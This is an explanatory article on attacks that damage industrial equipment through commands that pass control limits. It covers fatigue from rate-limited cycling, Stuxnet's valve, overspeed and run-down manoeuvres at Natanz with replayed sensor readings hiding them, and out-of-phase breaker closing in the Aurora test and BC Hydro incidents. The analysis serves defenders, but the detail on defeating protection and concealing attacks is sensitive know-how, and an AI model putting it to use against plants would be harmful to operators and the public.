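# Attacks That Damage Equipment Through Permitted Control Actions

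## How control limits work and why equipment can fail inside them

Industrial control systems are the sensors, computers and powered devices that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines, chillers and electricity grids. Engineers normally set fixed limits on what the system's central controller may command and how fast it may change a command. These limits prevent gross errors, such as a speed above a motor's rating, but equipment can still fail within them. Metal can crack after enough repetitions of a load it could easily bear once, a structure can shake apart when pushed repeatedly at its natural frequency, and two operations that are harmless separately can cause damage when they coincide. An intruder who controls the commands can cause these failures deliberately, and a badly designed controller can cause them by accident. The accidental failures matter more now that some plants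 let software trained on data or in simulation issue the commands.

### One command, from setpoint to pump

For example, a pump might lift water into a tank that supplies a factory. An operator enters a setpoint, the target value the controller has to hold, which here is a water level of 3 metres. Sensors, a controller, actuators and the communication between them must then work together, according to *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When the sensor reports 2.8 metres, the controller responds to the shortfall by raising its command from 70% to 76% of the pump's full speed. The actuator, the device that carries out the command, is here an electric drive. It supplies the motor with a higher frequency, so the pump speeds up and the level rises. The sensor then sends a new reading and the loop repeats, perhaps once a second. Every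 automated control function in a process plant has this structure, according to E2G's *Engineering 101*, an introduction for new engineers, though the actuator is more often a valve.

Four checks stand along the path. The numbers belong to an idealised tank 4 metres deep.

| Check | What it compares | What follows if the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Static bound | The commanded speed with a minimum of 40% and a maximum of 95% | The controller cuts the command back to the nearest bound |
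| Rate limit | The commanded speed with the one a second earlier, at most 2 points apart | The controller spreads the change over more seconds |
| Alarm | The measured level with 3.6 metres | An operator gets a warning |
| Protection system | The level at a separate float switch with 3.9 metres | The switch cuts the pump's power |

A static bound is a fixed minimum or maximum on one command or measurement, and a rate limit is a fixed maximum on how fast a command may change. If *u* is the commanded speed in per cent and commands are one second apart, a command goes through unaltered when 40 ≤ *u*(*t*) ≤ 95 and |*u*(*t*) − *u*(*t* − 1)| ≤ 2. The step from 70% to 76% therefore takes three seconds.

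The alarm and the protection system respond to measured changes in the water rather than to the controller's commands, so they react after a command is given, sometimes long after. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that walls and water loops store heat, so the effect of a heating or cooling command may become clearly visible only several control intervals later.

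A protection system is equipment separate from normal control that trips (shuts down) or isolates a machine when a measurement becomes dangerous. *Safety Instrumented Functions and Systems*, a textbook chapter, describes it as having a sensor, a controller and a final control element that carries out the shutdown. Keeping it separate protects the tank when normal control fails. If the ordinary level sensor sticks at 2.8 metres, the controller keeps filling and the alarm on that sensor stays silent, but the float switch still cuts the power at 3.9 metres. Langner (2013) writes in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, an analysis of the Stuxnet malware, that protection systems serve no purpose during normal operation and exist to detect abnormalities in the process before these destroy equipment or endanger people. In practice, a protection system detects only unusual readings of the quantities its designers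 chose to measure, and a float switch measures only level.

### Present values and whole histories

Every check in the table tests only the present value of something, or the present value and the one before it, but damage often depends on the whole history of values. If a day's pump speeds, recorded every second, were rearranged, the static bound would give the same result for every order because it tests each reading separately. But the order greatly affects the pump. Sorted from lowest to highest, the readings describe one slow climb, while in another order they describe thousands of swings up and down. The rate limit rules out orders with large jumps between consecutive readings, but it doesn't count the swings.

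A defender can calculate how quickly permitted commands could use up the pump's design life. Suppose the speed swings between 60% and 90% as fast as the rate limit allows. At 2 points a second, each 30-point change takes 15 seconds, so a swing up and back takes 30 seconds and a day holds 2,880 of them. If the pump's designer allowed for ten such swings a day over twenty years, the design total is 73,000, which the pump reaches in about 25 days. No command in those 25 days breaks a limit. If the average speed of 75% matches what the factory draws, the water level barely moves, so neither the alarm nor the float switch is triggered. With a tighter rate limit, the pump would take longer to reach its design total but would still reach it.

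A real pump might not fail on that schedule, because the arithmetic leaves out how hard each swing loads its parts. Such finite allowances are common, though. In *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2025) note that the components of heating and ventilation systems have finite switching cycles and last longer when they switch fewer times a day.

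A within-envelope attack deliberately damages equipment using commands that each pass the plant's static bounds and rate limits. Langner divides a cyber-physical attack into an IT layer, through which malware spreads; a control layer, where it manipulates the process; and a physical layer, where the damage occurs. We leave out the IT layer and assume the attacker can already issue any command the limits allow.

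*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) also sets aside the prevention of intrusions and examines how the physical plant can stay safe after one. Its design addresses a weakness in the assumption, which depends on the limits staying in force. Limits often sit in the same controller that issues the commands, so an intruder who can rewrite the commands may also be able to rewrite the limits. In *S3A*, a complex controller that nobody has fully verified runs the plant until the plant's state comes close to violating a safety condition. A simple safety controller then takes over. Both this controller and the module that decides when to switch run on separate, trusted hardware. Once the intruder can't reach the limits, the assumption describes the worst the intruder can still do. It also covers accidents, because a faulty controller can't send any command that the assumed attacker couldn't.

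### Five ways to do harm with permitted commands

Periodic driving builds up a large movement from small pushes timed to match the structure's own motion, as when a parent pushes a child on a swing. Engineers call this large response resonance, and a structure that can bend or twist has natural frequencies at which it occurs. Repeated cycling can cause damage without matching those frequencies. A paperclip bent back and forth will eventually snap at almost any tempo. Cracking under repeated loads that are each too small to break the part is called fatigue, and the pump speed that repeatedly rises and falls is an example. Resonance makes fatigue worse because it makes every cycle larger.

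A permitted command can damage equipment if it is given at the wrong moment. A driver may roll forward at walking pace and may select reverse, but engaging reverse while the car is still rolling damages the gearbox. Engaging it a second or two later, once the car has stopped, does no harm.

A bad combination is a set of commands that are each permitted but cause damage when in force together. For example, driving with the handbrake on overheats the brakes, although the accelerator and the lever are both in positions that the manufacturer provided. Similarly, the tank's pump may run at 80% and the valve at the pump's outlet may close, each within its bounds, but together they leave the pump churning the same water until it overheats. Separate bounds on speed and valve position cannot prevent this, because each bound applies to one command regardless of the other.

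A setpoint can drift slowly, in steps far below any rate limit, until the machine runs constantly at the edge of its range. Its designers expected it to run there only briefly, so it can wear down without ever crossing a limit. Operators may get used to each new reading before the next step comes.

### Three meanings of "permitted"

People easily confuse three meanings of "permitted". In the weakest sense, the controller accepts the command because its value passes the programmed checks. In a stricter sense, the command keeps the plant inside its operating envelope, the set of values within which its designers allow it to run. In the third, physical sense, the machine can survive what the command does to it.

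Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) gives the full operating envelope for most of the company's data centres as 18 to 30 °C for air temperature and 13 to 80% for relative humidity. These ranges do not limit how often the fans and dampers that maintain them may change speed or position.

A steady value that passes the checks usually lies within the envelope and does not break the machine, because careful engineers program the checks to match the envelope and designers leave a margin between the envelope and the point of failure. If the checks are looser than the envelope, they can allow values outside it. Mohan and colleagues describe how Stuxnet drove motors at frequencies outside the normal range, which the controller still passed on. A sequence of values well inside the envelope can also break a machine, because what the machine can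 survive depends on its age, its wear and what else is happening to it. In the 2007 Aurora test, a diesel generator failed when routine breaker operations were carried out at the wrong moment.

If the programmed checks are looser than the equipment's safe operating envelope, engineers can correct the limits. Adjusting those limits helps much less when the harm comes from the repetition or timing of permitted actions.

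### Learned controllers in working plants

The controller at the tank follows a rule that an engineer wrote, whereas a learned controller acquires its behaviour by training on data or in simulation. The usual method is reinforcement learning (RL), which trains the controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, such as energy saved minus a penalty for overheating. Often the learned part only writes setpoints, and conventional control loops drive the actuators to meet them.

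Cooling is the best-documented use. Since 2021, Meta has used a controller trained in simulation to adjust the airflow into data centres, and it reports 20% less fan energy and 4% less water use in one pilot region. In a March release, Phaidra (2026), which sells such controllers, describes one running on liquid-cooled AI hardware, including machines of the cloud provider CoreWeave. Conventional control responds only after the coolant warms up, which takes three to five minutes. Phaidra's agent measures the server racks' electrical power and sends a new setpoint to the cooling unit in under ten seconds. The company says this cut temperature overshoots by 75 to 80%. Because the command goes out before the temperature has changed, a temperature check at that moment would detect nothing.

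Process plants have also adopted RL control. In October 2025, the Japanese automation supplier Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its RL agents were working at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they control the removal of acid gas. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports preliminary savings of 10 to 15% in steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gas) and about 5% in power. Other plants keep a person between the model and the controls. At the chemical maker Evonik, a model recommends operating conditions, and the published method has operators review them before adjusting anything, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. Researchers have also trained RL controllers for storage dispatch, which means deciding when a battery charges and discharges and at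 what power.

Most of these figures come from the companies that built or bought the systems. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, but it does count live trials in two commercial buildings.

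Learned controllers are limited in much the same way as the pump. RLCore's *Safety guardrails*, a vendor's description, lists allowed ranges for setpoints, a limit on the change per step, limits on process variables, alarms to operators and an off switch. Suppliers also introduce the controllers cautiously. At Fadhili, Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator of the plant, brought them in over three phases and, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, connected them to the existing control system to use its safety functions. Phaidra's *AI controls support AI demand surge* describes setpoint limits that are kept tighter than the plant needs until operators trust the controller. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes a "shadow mode" in which the agent computes commands from live data and the plant only logs them.

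Government advice is more cautious than the suppliers' practice. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, recommends that operators limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. It also recommends keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. At Fadhili, by contrast, operators report far fewer manual interventions.

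How much a control limit guarantees depends on what it restricts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that in the building trials, the controller could by design keep its own actions within limits, but limits on future sensor readings held only if the prediction model was right. When no safe action remained, the old controller took over.

The system in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) goes further than most by testing each command in a digital twin, a simulation kept current with live sensor data, before the command reaches the cooling plant of a working data centre. It replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one, and an expert may review the result. In tests the method saved up to 4.09% of energy without breaching service requirements. Its safety condition, which can express temperature and power limits, has the form *C*(*s*,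 *a*) ≤ *ε*, where *s* is the present state of the plant, *a* the proposed action and *ε* the threshold. The condition must hold at every moment, but the system checks each moment separately. A pump's ten-thousandth swing of the month can therefore have the same *s* and *a* as its first, unless engineers include the count of past swings in *s*.

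## Stuxnet's two attacks on the centrifuges at Natanz

The Stuxnet malware attacked the controllers of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in two ways. A version in circulation by November 2007 raised the gas pressure inside the plant's centrifuges, and a version from 2009 changed how fast they spun. In both cases the operators' screens showed normal values. Fixed limits on pressure and speed could have stopped most of what the malware did, but one manoeuvre would have stayed within them.

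In Langner's three-layer account, both attacks originate in the physical layer. The attackers started with a weakness there, the centrifuge's fragile rotor, and only then looked for controls that could strain it. The rotor is a thin metal tube that turns about a thousand times a second. The load on its wall depends on gas pressure and speed, and at Natanz a different control system governed each. At the control layer, the attackers mostly used legitimate features of the Siemens controllers, which a vendor can't remove with a quick patch as it would a programming error.

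### Fragile machines and the system that kept them running

A gas centrifuge separates the uranium isotope that reactors and weapons need from the slightly heavier one that makes up most natural uranium. Operators feed the uranium into the spinning rotor as uranium hexafluoride gas. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, so one pipe can draw off gas slightly richer in the lighter isotope (the product) while another takes the remainder (the tails). Because a single centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, plants connect many of them in a cascade, where each stage sends its product forward to the next stage and its tails back to the one before. At the time of the attacks, a cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, and fresh gas entered at the tenth.

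Iran's IR-1 centrifuge was based on a European design from around 1970, and it broke often. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites an estimated failure rate of up to 10% a year from officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects the plant. Iran often ran the machines below their nominal speed to reduce breakage. It could also build them faster than they failed, so it could tolerate the losses as long as one failure did not cause others.

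A crashing rotor releases a pulse of hot gas that can travel down the cascade and destroy more machines, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). To limit this damage, Iran used a Cascade Protection System, which had a vibration sensor and three fast-acting valves on each centrifuge. When a machine vibrated too much, the system isolated it by shutting its valves within milliseconds. The rotor then slowed to a stop, and engineers replaced it while the cascade kept working.

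Isolation created a second problem, because shutting off several machines in a stage left the gas fewer to flow through and raised its pressure. Iran therefore gave each stage an exhaust valve, which opened when the pressure passed a threshold and released gas into a dump system. Langner points out that the European company Urenco ran basically the same centrifuge design without these valves.

The float switch in the tank example cuts the pump's power by itself. But the valves at Natanz were operated by programmable controllers, so anyone who could reprogram those controllers could use the protection system against the centrifuges.

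### Gas with no way out

*Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, describes the pressure attack. The malware first waited about a month, until the cascades had settled into steady operation. It then recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop. During the replay, the malware shut the isolation valves of 110 of a cascade's 164 centrifuges, including all those in the stages at both ends but none in the feed stage. On Langner's reading, gas therefore kept entering the cascade but could not leave as product or tails.

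The looped recording also kept alarms from going off, because values from normal operation never cross an alarm threshold. The plant's control program kept running, but it received the recorded values, and the malware discarded its commands. Symantec adds that operators could not have changed a valve during an attack. To see the true pressure, they would have needed a sensor whose signal did not pass through the infected controllers.

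The exhaust valves should have opened as the pressure rose. Langner assumes, with some uncertainty, that the malware falsified the measurements that controlled them. McDonald and colleagues instead thought these "auxiliary valves" controlled the flow into or out of each stage. The Langner Group, Langner's consultancy, argued that the first fifteen were overpressure relief valves, because a control-room screen filmed in 2010 shows gas flowing through them only outwards, to a separate collector pipe. If the Langner Group is right, Natanz already had a fixed limit on pressure at every stage, and the attackers had to defeat it.

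An attack run lasted until the pressure near the feed stage exceeded five times its expected value, or for about two hours at most. The malware then opened most of the auxiliary valves, which probably emptied the cascade into the dump system, and went back to waiting.

### Early wear or immediate wreckage

Langner thinks the pressure attack was meant to strain rotors so that they would break early, though not necessarily while an attack was running. His main evidence is that the malware closely monitored the pressure and the state of the centrifuges, and that it stopped itself. Attackers who wanted a catastrophe could have left the valves shut until the gas turned solid. Hundreds of centrifuges per infected controller would then have crashed together, and Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily in the wreckage.

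Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the enrichment programme back two years, and he doubts that destroying every operating centrifuge at once would have delayed it longer. In the summer of 2010, Iran was operating about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. Steady unexplained breakage also led engineers to doubt their own control systems.

The fivefold pressure condition suggests a more violent attack, and the Institute for Science and International Security concludes that it was meant to raise the pressure far enough to damage or destroy centrifuges. The institute estimates that the gas at an IR-1's rotor wall is normally at 20 to 30 torr (atmospheric pressure is 760) and that uranium hexafluoride solidifies at about 130 torr at 27 °C. Five times the normal pressure is 100 to 150 torr, so the gas could solidify on the wall. An uneven layer would unbalance the rotor, which could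 then wobble until it damaged its bearings or struck the casing. Even a uniform layer would add weight that the wall might not bear.

The institute does not think the attackers wanted to wreck whole cascades either, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Of the 54 centrifuges left open, 24 were in the feed stage. The institute expects the pressure to rise faster in the other stages, so the 30 centrifuges there would fail first, and the attack might end before the feed stage was damaged. In that case, about 18% of the cascade would be lost. At worst, all 54 would fail. The institute suggests that a partial loss would have suited the attackers, because too many broken centrifuges would have made the operator suspicious.

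The figures tend to support the institute's view that one run broke rotors rather than only straining them. Langner himself gives a lower pressure for solidification, about 100 millibar (75 torr) at room temperature. Even a rotor that started at 20 torr would pass that point if its pressure rose fivefold. But the starting pressure is a theoretical estimate, and the temperature of the gas strongly affects the result. With a modest error in either, the calculation would show a period of heavy strain instead of a crash.

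### Too fast, then almost to a stop

By 2009 the attackers had turned to the Centrifuge Drive System. The new version of the malware still contained the code for the pressure attack but no longer ran it. Instead, it sent commands to the converters that supply current to the centrifuges' motors. Each centrifuge has its own motor, and the frequency of the current determines the motor's speed. According to Langner, the normal speed is 63,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). The malware commanded 84,600 rpm for fifteen minutes, including the time needed to accelerate.

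The stress on a spinning rotor's wall grows with the square of the speed, so at 84,600 rpm it would be (84,600 ÷ 63,000)², or about 1.8, times normal. Albright and colleagues calculate that the wall would then be moving at 443 metres per second, while the aluminium tube can withstand at most about 440 to 450. They doubt that the rotors got that far, because they estimate from the converters' acceleration that the speed would have reached roughly 79,000 to 83,000 rpm by the end of the fifteen minutes. A rotor might still have broken, because reaching those speeds could have taken it past a resonant frequency.

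About a month later the malware slowed the centrifuges instead. It commanded a speed of 120 rpm, practically a standstill, and then returned them to normal speed, all within fifty minutes. Langner takes this second manoeuvre as a sign that the overspeed had left many machines intact, since slowing them would otherwise have had little point. The two manoeuvres then alternated, with about 27 days between them.

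Slowing an IR-1 down is risky because it has critical speeds below its normal operating speed. No rotor is perfectly balanced, so each turn pushes it slightly sideways. At a critical speed, these pushes match one of the rotor's natural frequencies, so the vibration grows. The centrifuge has to pass through these speeds whenever it starts or stops, and Langner writes that it can break any time it does.

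The malware commanded a drastic change in speed, but the converters probably didn't produce one. Sudden braking would predictably have wrecked the machines, and Langner thinks the converters more likely slowed them smoothly, as in an ordinary run-down. Albright and colleagues suggest the slowing may have been so gradual that the speed had fallen by less than 12,000 rpm when the attack ended. The rotors would then have crossed fewer critical speeds than the command implied, and perhaps none.

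Analysts disagree about how the speed attack stayed hidden. According to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, the malware recorded the normal speeds and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet and says that only the pressure attack used a recording. In his account, the malware suspended the plant's normal control program during the speed attack, so the controller's memory kept the last speeds it had received. Unchanging speeds look normal on a screen because the rotors usually turn at a constant speed. Langner remarks that staff in the cascade hall could have heard 164 or more machines slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their protective headsets.

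The later version also did not interfere with the Cascade Protection System, so the system's valves would still have shut if a rotor cracked. This would have protected the surrounding centrifuges but not saved the cracked rotor.

### Testing each step against a fixed limit

| Step | Fixed limit that applies | Would the limit have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting isolation valves | Each valve may be open or shut | No |
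| Letting the pressure rise fivefold | Pressure threshold that opens the exhaust valve | Yes, if the readings were true |
| Raising the speed to 84,600 rpm | Maximum speed in the drive | Yes, if the intruder could not change it |
| Lowering the speed to 120 rpm and returning | Maximum speed in the drive | No |

The overspeed attack commanded a speed a third above normal, so a maximum set a few per cent above normal would have reduced it. The drives had a maximum frequency setting, but Symantec found that the malware rewrote it and switched off the drive's supervision of its own limits. A maximum set on separate hardware, where *S3A* puts its safety checks, would have stayed in force.

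Even that maximum speed would not have prevented the run-down, because the rotor passes through every speed between 63,000 rpm and zero whenever it stops normally. A minimum speed would have prevented it, but engineers could not then have stopped a centrifuge for repair.

A rate limit might have made the run-down more dangerous, because a rotor needs to pass quickly through its critical speeds, where it vibrates badly. For example, an idealised rotor might run at 1,000 rpm and vibrate badly between 400 and 450 rpm. If its speed may change by 25 rpm each second, it can cross that band in two seconds. If an engineer tightens the limit to 1 rpm each second, the crossing takes at least 50 seconds, and the vibration has much longer to build.

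Albright and colleagues explain that a rotor can become unbalanced and crash if it slows down with uranium hexafluoride still inside, so the plant's safety systems quickly empty the centrifuges when something goes wrong. Slowing the rotor and having gas in it are each permitted, but a rule that allowed the rotor to slow only after the gas was removed would have caught the combination. Symantec's researchers told the institute that they found nothing in Stuxnet to stop the plant from dumping the gas, so a separate safety system may have saved some machines.

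Repetition also matters, as it did for the tank's pump. With 27 days between manoeuvres, each centrifuge would have gone through the run-down about every 54 days, or nearly seven times a year.

In the pressure attack, each valve command was one the protection system routinely gave when a centrifuge failed. The harm came from closing the valves on 110 centrifuges while the feed stayed open, and possibly from how long the valves stayed closed. Operators normally reopen the valves on healthy centrifuges within a few minutes. The institute suspects that gas trapped for longer heats up as it circulates and can damage even an isolated centrifuge, though it calls this case poorly understood. The attack as a whole was not a within-envelope attack, because the pressure went far outside the operating envelope and the threshold check at each stage would have detected this if it had received true readings.

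The run-down used only permitted speeds, and it is the only part of Stuxnet that fits the definition of a within-envelope attack. The fit is imperfect because the malware also changed the drives' settings and silenced their warnings before slowing the rotors. McDonald and colleagues describe Stuxnet as making machinery operate outside its safe or normal envelope, which is accurate for the overspeed and the rise in pressure.

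### What happened to the centrifuges

Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, according to Albright and colleagues, who worked from the IAEA's quarterly reports. The plant had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009. Even at a failure rate of 10% a year, it should have lost only about 220 in three months. The problems were concentrated in one module of 18 cascades. Twelve of these were enriching uranium in June 2009 and only six in November, and by the end of January at least 11 of the 18 had suffered a major problem.

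The malware's code is also evidence that it targeted the IR-1. After slowing the motors, it returned them to 1,064 hertz, exactly the nominal frequency that a government official had given the institute for this centrifuge in 2008. President Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges".

Other evidence leaves some doubt about whether Stuxnet caused the damage. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the types of frequency converter that Stuxnet looked for. A batch of badly made centrifuges could have failed without any attack, although they thought it odd that such machines would have lasted so long first. Production of enriched uranium also rose between November 2009 and February 2010. They judged Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the damage, but said questions remained. Langner is more cautious about the outcome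 than about the attackers' intentions. He warns that the problems in the IAEA's 2009 reports could have had a completely different cause, since no information exists on how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

Estimates of the damage changed as analysts learned more. At the end of 2010, The Langner Group expected that Stuxnet had damaged many more than 984 centrifuges (the equivalent of six cascades). Three years later, Langner accepted that it had not destroyed a substantial number or significantly cut production, and he argued that the attackers had never intended it to. In 2013, the institute believed that the speed attack had destroyed most of the centrifuges in each cascade it hit.

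The institute also looked for traces of the earlier pressure attack. Up to 20% of the centrifuges had crashed in the plant's first phase of operation, close to the 18% the institute calculated for the attack. In late 2008 and early 2009, the average output per centrifuge fell sharply while the number of machines in use stayed about the same. The institute called its conclusion preliminary and acknowledged that incompetent operation could also explain the 20%. The IAEA's figures cannot show which explanation is right, because they cover centrifuges and uranium but not the causes of rotor failures, and rotors had been breaking at Natanz since before the attacks began.

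## The Aurora generator test and the timing of breaker commands

The evidence that Stuxnet broke centrifuges is indirect. In the Aurora test of March 2007, however, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, deliberately wrecked a large diesel generator and filmed it. They opened and closed the circuit breaker that connected the generator to the grid. Utilities open and close breakers every day, but these commands did harm because the breaker closed while the generator and the grid were out of sync.

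### What a generator has to match

The voltage on a grid rises and falls in a wave 50 or 60 times a second, and a generator produces the same kind of wave. Before the breaker between them closes, the two waves must match in frequency (how many there are each second), voltage (how high they rise) and phase (whether they peak at the same instant). A generator that matches the grid in all three is in synchronism with it. Engineers measure phase difference in degrees. A full wave is 360°, so at a difference of 180° one voltage peaks as the other reaches its lowest point.

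If the breaker closes when the generator is in synchronism with the grid, hardly any current flows at first. If it closes out of phase, the voltage difference drives a large current through the generator's windings, and the resulting magnetic force wrenches the rotor towards the grid's phase. The heavy engine or turbine at the other end of the shaft keeps turning as before, so the shaft twists.

Nagpal, Gu and colleagues, in *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro*, estimate the largest electrical torque (twisting force) with a simple relation:

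*T* ≈ (*V*² ÷ *X*) × [sin *δ* + 2 sin(*δ*/2)]

*T* is a multiple of the generator's rated torque, and *V* is the voltage as a multiple of normal. *X* is the combined reactance (opposition to alternating current) of the generator, its transformer and the grid, and *δ* is the phase difference when the breaker closes. The first term is the steady torque produced by the phase difference between the two voltages, which is greatest at 90°. The second comes from a temporary one-sided surge in the current just after closing, which is greatest at 180°. Their sum peaks at 120°.

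Suppose an engineer has to decide how closely an idealised machine must match the grid before its breaker may close. With *V* = 1 and *X* = 0.4, the relation gives these values:

| Phase difference at closing | Largest torque, as a multiple of rated torque |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0 |
| 10° | 0.9 |
| 20° | 1.7 |
| 60° | 4.7 |
| 180° | 5.0 |

Closing the breaker 10° out of phase strains the shaft no more than running at full power does, and Nagpal and colleagues report that the US standards for generators treat 10° as a reasonable limit. A weak grid or a long line adds reactance, which lowers every figure in the table.

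A generator must be designed to survive a short circuit at its own terminals, though each such event may shorten its life. The worst out-of-phase closings can be more severe than this design allows for. They might require engineers to rewind the stator (the fixed windings) or replace the rotor, according to a standard quoted in *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011), a study by EPRI, the US utilities' research institute.

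### The test in Idaho

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the project through its programme for control-system security. The generator weighed 27 tons, according to Waltman's *Aurora*, and accounts usually put its rating at 2.25 megawatts. Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020) dates the test to 3 March 2007, while other accounts give 4 March. The laboratory had already damaged a small motor in the same way in 2006.

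Earlier hacking demonstrations had not persuaded industry executives that an intruder could break machinery. In the Aurora test, the researchers used a laptop to send commands to a protective relay, a device that measures currents and voltages and operates a breaker. The breaker repeatedly disconnected the generator and reconnected it out of phase.

*Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability* (Zeller, 2011) describes the film that CNN broadcast that September. The machine jolts and throws off small pieces of the coupling between engine and generator. After more than a dozen hits, white smoke from the coupling fills the room. Instruments reportedly recorded torques up to five times normal. The test destroyed the coupling and damaged 14 of the engine's 16 cylinders, according to Control Global's *18 years later* (2025). The engine was beyond repair, and its owners sold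 it for scrap.

Joe Weiss, a consultant on control-system security, writes in Control Global that the grid operator knew about the test but saw no effect until the generator was destroyed. Zeller, who disputes much else about the test, also reports that monitoring of the surrounding grid showed nothing noticeable. A generator of this size is small compared with the grid, so a shock that breaks it can have little effect on the network.

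### Two permitted commands and a patient protection system

Operators open a breaker to take a line out of service, and relays open it to cut off a short circuit. Automatic equipment often closes it again soon afterwards, because many faults, such as those caused by lightning, clear by themselves. A static bound therefore has to allow both the open and closed positions. The command to close is also the same whether or not the two sides of the breaker are synchronized.

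The phase difference changes while the breaker is open. A generator that has been sending power to the grid loses its load, but its engine keeps driving it, so it speeds up and its phase moves ahead of the grid's. How quickly the phase moves depends on how much power the generator was sending and how heavy its rotating parts are.

A breaker can open and close again before the generator's protection system disconnects the machine, because engineers design protection to tolerate brief disturbances. Zeller explains that relays average several measurements, so that one bad reading does not shut down a generator, and that engineers usually add a further delay. Grid rules encourage this tolerance because generators that disconnected at every short dip in voltage or frequency would make the grid less stable.

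The breaker that opens may also be some distance from the generator. The generator's own breaker then stays closed, with the same voltage on both sides, so a relay comparing the two sides detects no difference. EPRI points out that when a single line connects the generator to the grid, the torque is the same whichever breaker along it closes. A separated generator may even keep running at almost normal frequency if the customers still connected to it use as much power as it produces. EPRI concludes that no protection function at the generator can reliably detect every separation.

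### Was the generator properly protected?

Zeller works for Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories (SEL), which makes protective relays. He says the demonstration lacked three safeguards: vibration switches, a limit on the engine's speed, and a synchronism check on the breaker that tied the generator to the grid. A synchronism check blocks a closing command unless the two sides of the breaker match. According to Zeller, the relay had this function, but the team disabled it as part of the simulated attack. He also complains that the demonstration treated passwords, alarms and the need for local knowledge as trivial obstacles to a real intruder.

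Weiss denies that anyone disabled the protection. He says that independent consultants configured it to industry standards, that industry observers reviewed it, and that all the usual protection for such a generator was switched on, including synchronism-check relays and vibration sensors. In his 2020 article, he adds that nobody hacked the relays or bypassed their protection. He quotes three industry participants who found the result realistic, but the quotations don't mention which protective functions were active.

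Both sides had a stake in the answer. If ordinary protection had failed, SEL's existing relays would look inadequate, whereas Weiss was working on a Defense Department programme to install additional devices. Neither has published the relay settings that would settle the matter. *What You Need to Know (and Don't) About the AURORA Vulnerability*, which Weiss co-wrote for Power Magazine, acknowledged that little public information documented the test. In 2014 DHS released 840 pages about the test to a man who had asked about an unrelated series of cyberattacks with a similar name. The argument continued, and Weiss was still insisting in 2020 that the test had not been rigged.

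The physics supports Zeller's account of the synchronism check. A working check should have stopped the breaker from closing far out of phase, but the breaker closed anyway. The check must have been switched off, missing from that breaker, badly set or too slow to withdraw an earlier permission. Weiss could still be right that a check was active if it was supervising a different breaker.

More importantly, the two men agree that standard generator protection is not sufficient against a well-executed attack of this kind, as Zeller (2010) writes in *Myth or Reality*. The documents support that claim and clearly show that repeated out-of-phase closing can wreck a generator. They do not show that the attack would work on a machine with a sound synchronism check on every breaker that can connect it to the grid.

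### Two accidents at BC Hydro

In December 2021 the Canadian utility BC Hydro twice connected a 526 megavolt-ampere hydroelectric generator to its grid exactly half a cycle out of phase, without noticing. The generator was well over a hundred times the size of the one in the Idaho test. Nagpal and colleagues, who include BC Hydro engineers, traced the error to a small voltage transformer that an installer had wired backwards after relying on the layout in a drawing instead of reading the terminal labels.

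This transformer supplied the voltage reading from one side of the breaker to the automatic synchroniser, the dial that operators use for manual closing, and the synchronism-check relay. All three therefore indicated a perfect match when the true difference was 180°. A test before start-up should have caught the mistake, but a worker missed one measurement. The official report showed perfect values because it had been filled in from the previous unit's report.

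On 3 December, another generator at the plant tripped just after the closing. Staff found a fault in that generator's control software and stopped investigating. They suspected that the synchroniser had closed the breaker at a bad angle, but did not consider that the error could be 180°. On 7 December they closed the breaker by hand to be more careful. They followed the dial exactly, which again connected the generator 180° out of phase. The current reached about five times its rated value. Several protection functions registered the disturbance, but none tripped, and the crew carried on with a 30-hour transformer test before anyone examined the recordings.

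Nagpal and colleagues used the recorded voltages and currents to calculate a torque of about four times the rated value. The simple relation gives about 5.3 times for this machine, which is somewhat too high but roughly the right size. A lightning fault 91 kilometres away had put 2.3 times the rated torque on a similar generator in 2018, but only for a twentieth of a second, while the 2021 disturbance lasted more than a second.

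The paper concludes that every protection function behaved correctly by not tripping, because none was designed to detect this condition. Nobody felt the shock either, because the generator is inside a mountain. The event strongly supports the claim that ordinary generator protection leaves a gap, and it happened at a working plant where nobody was trying to demonstrate one.

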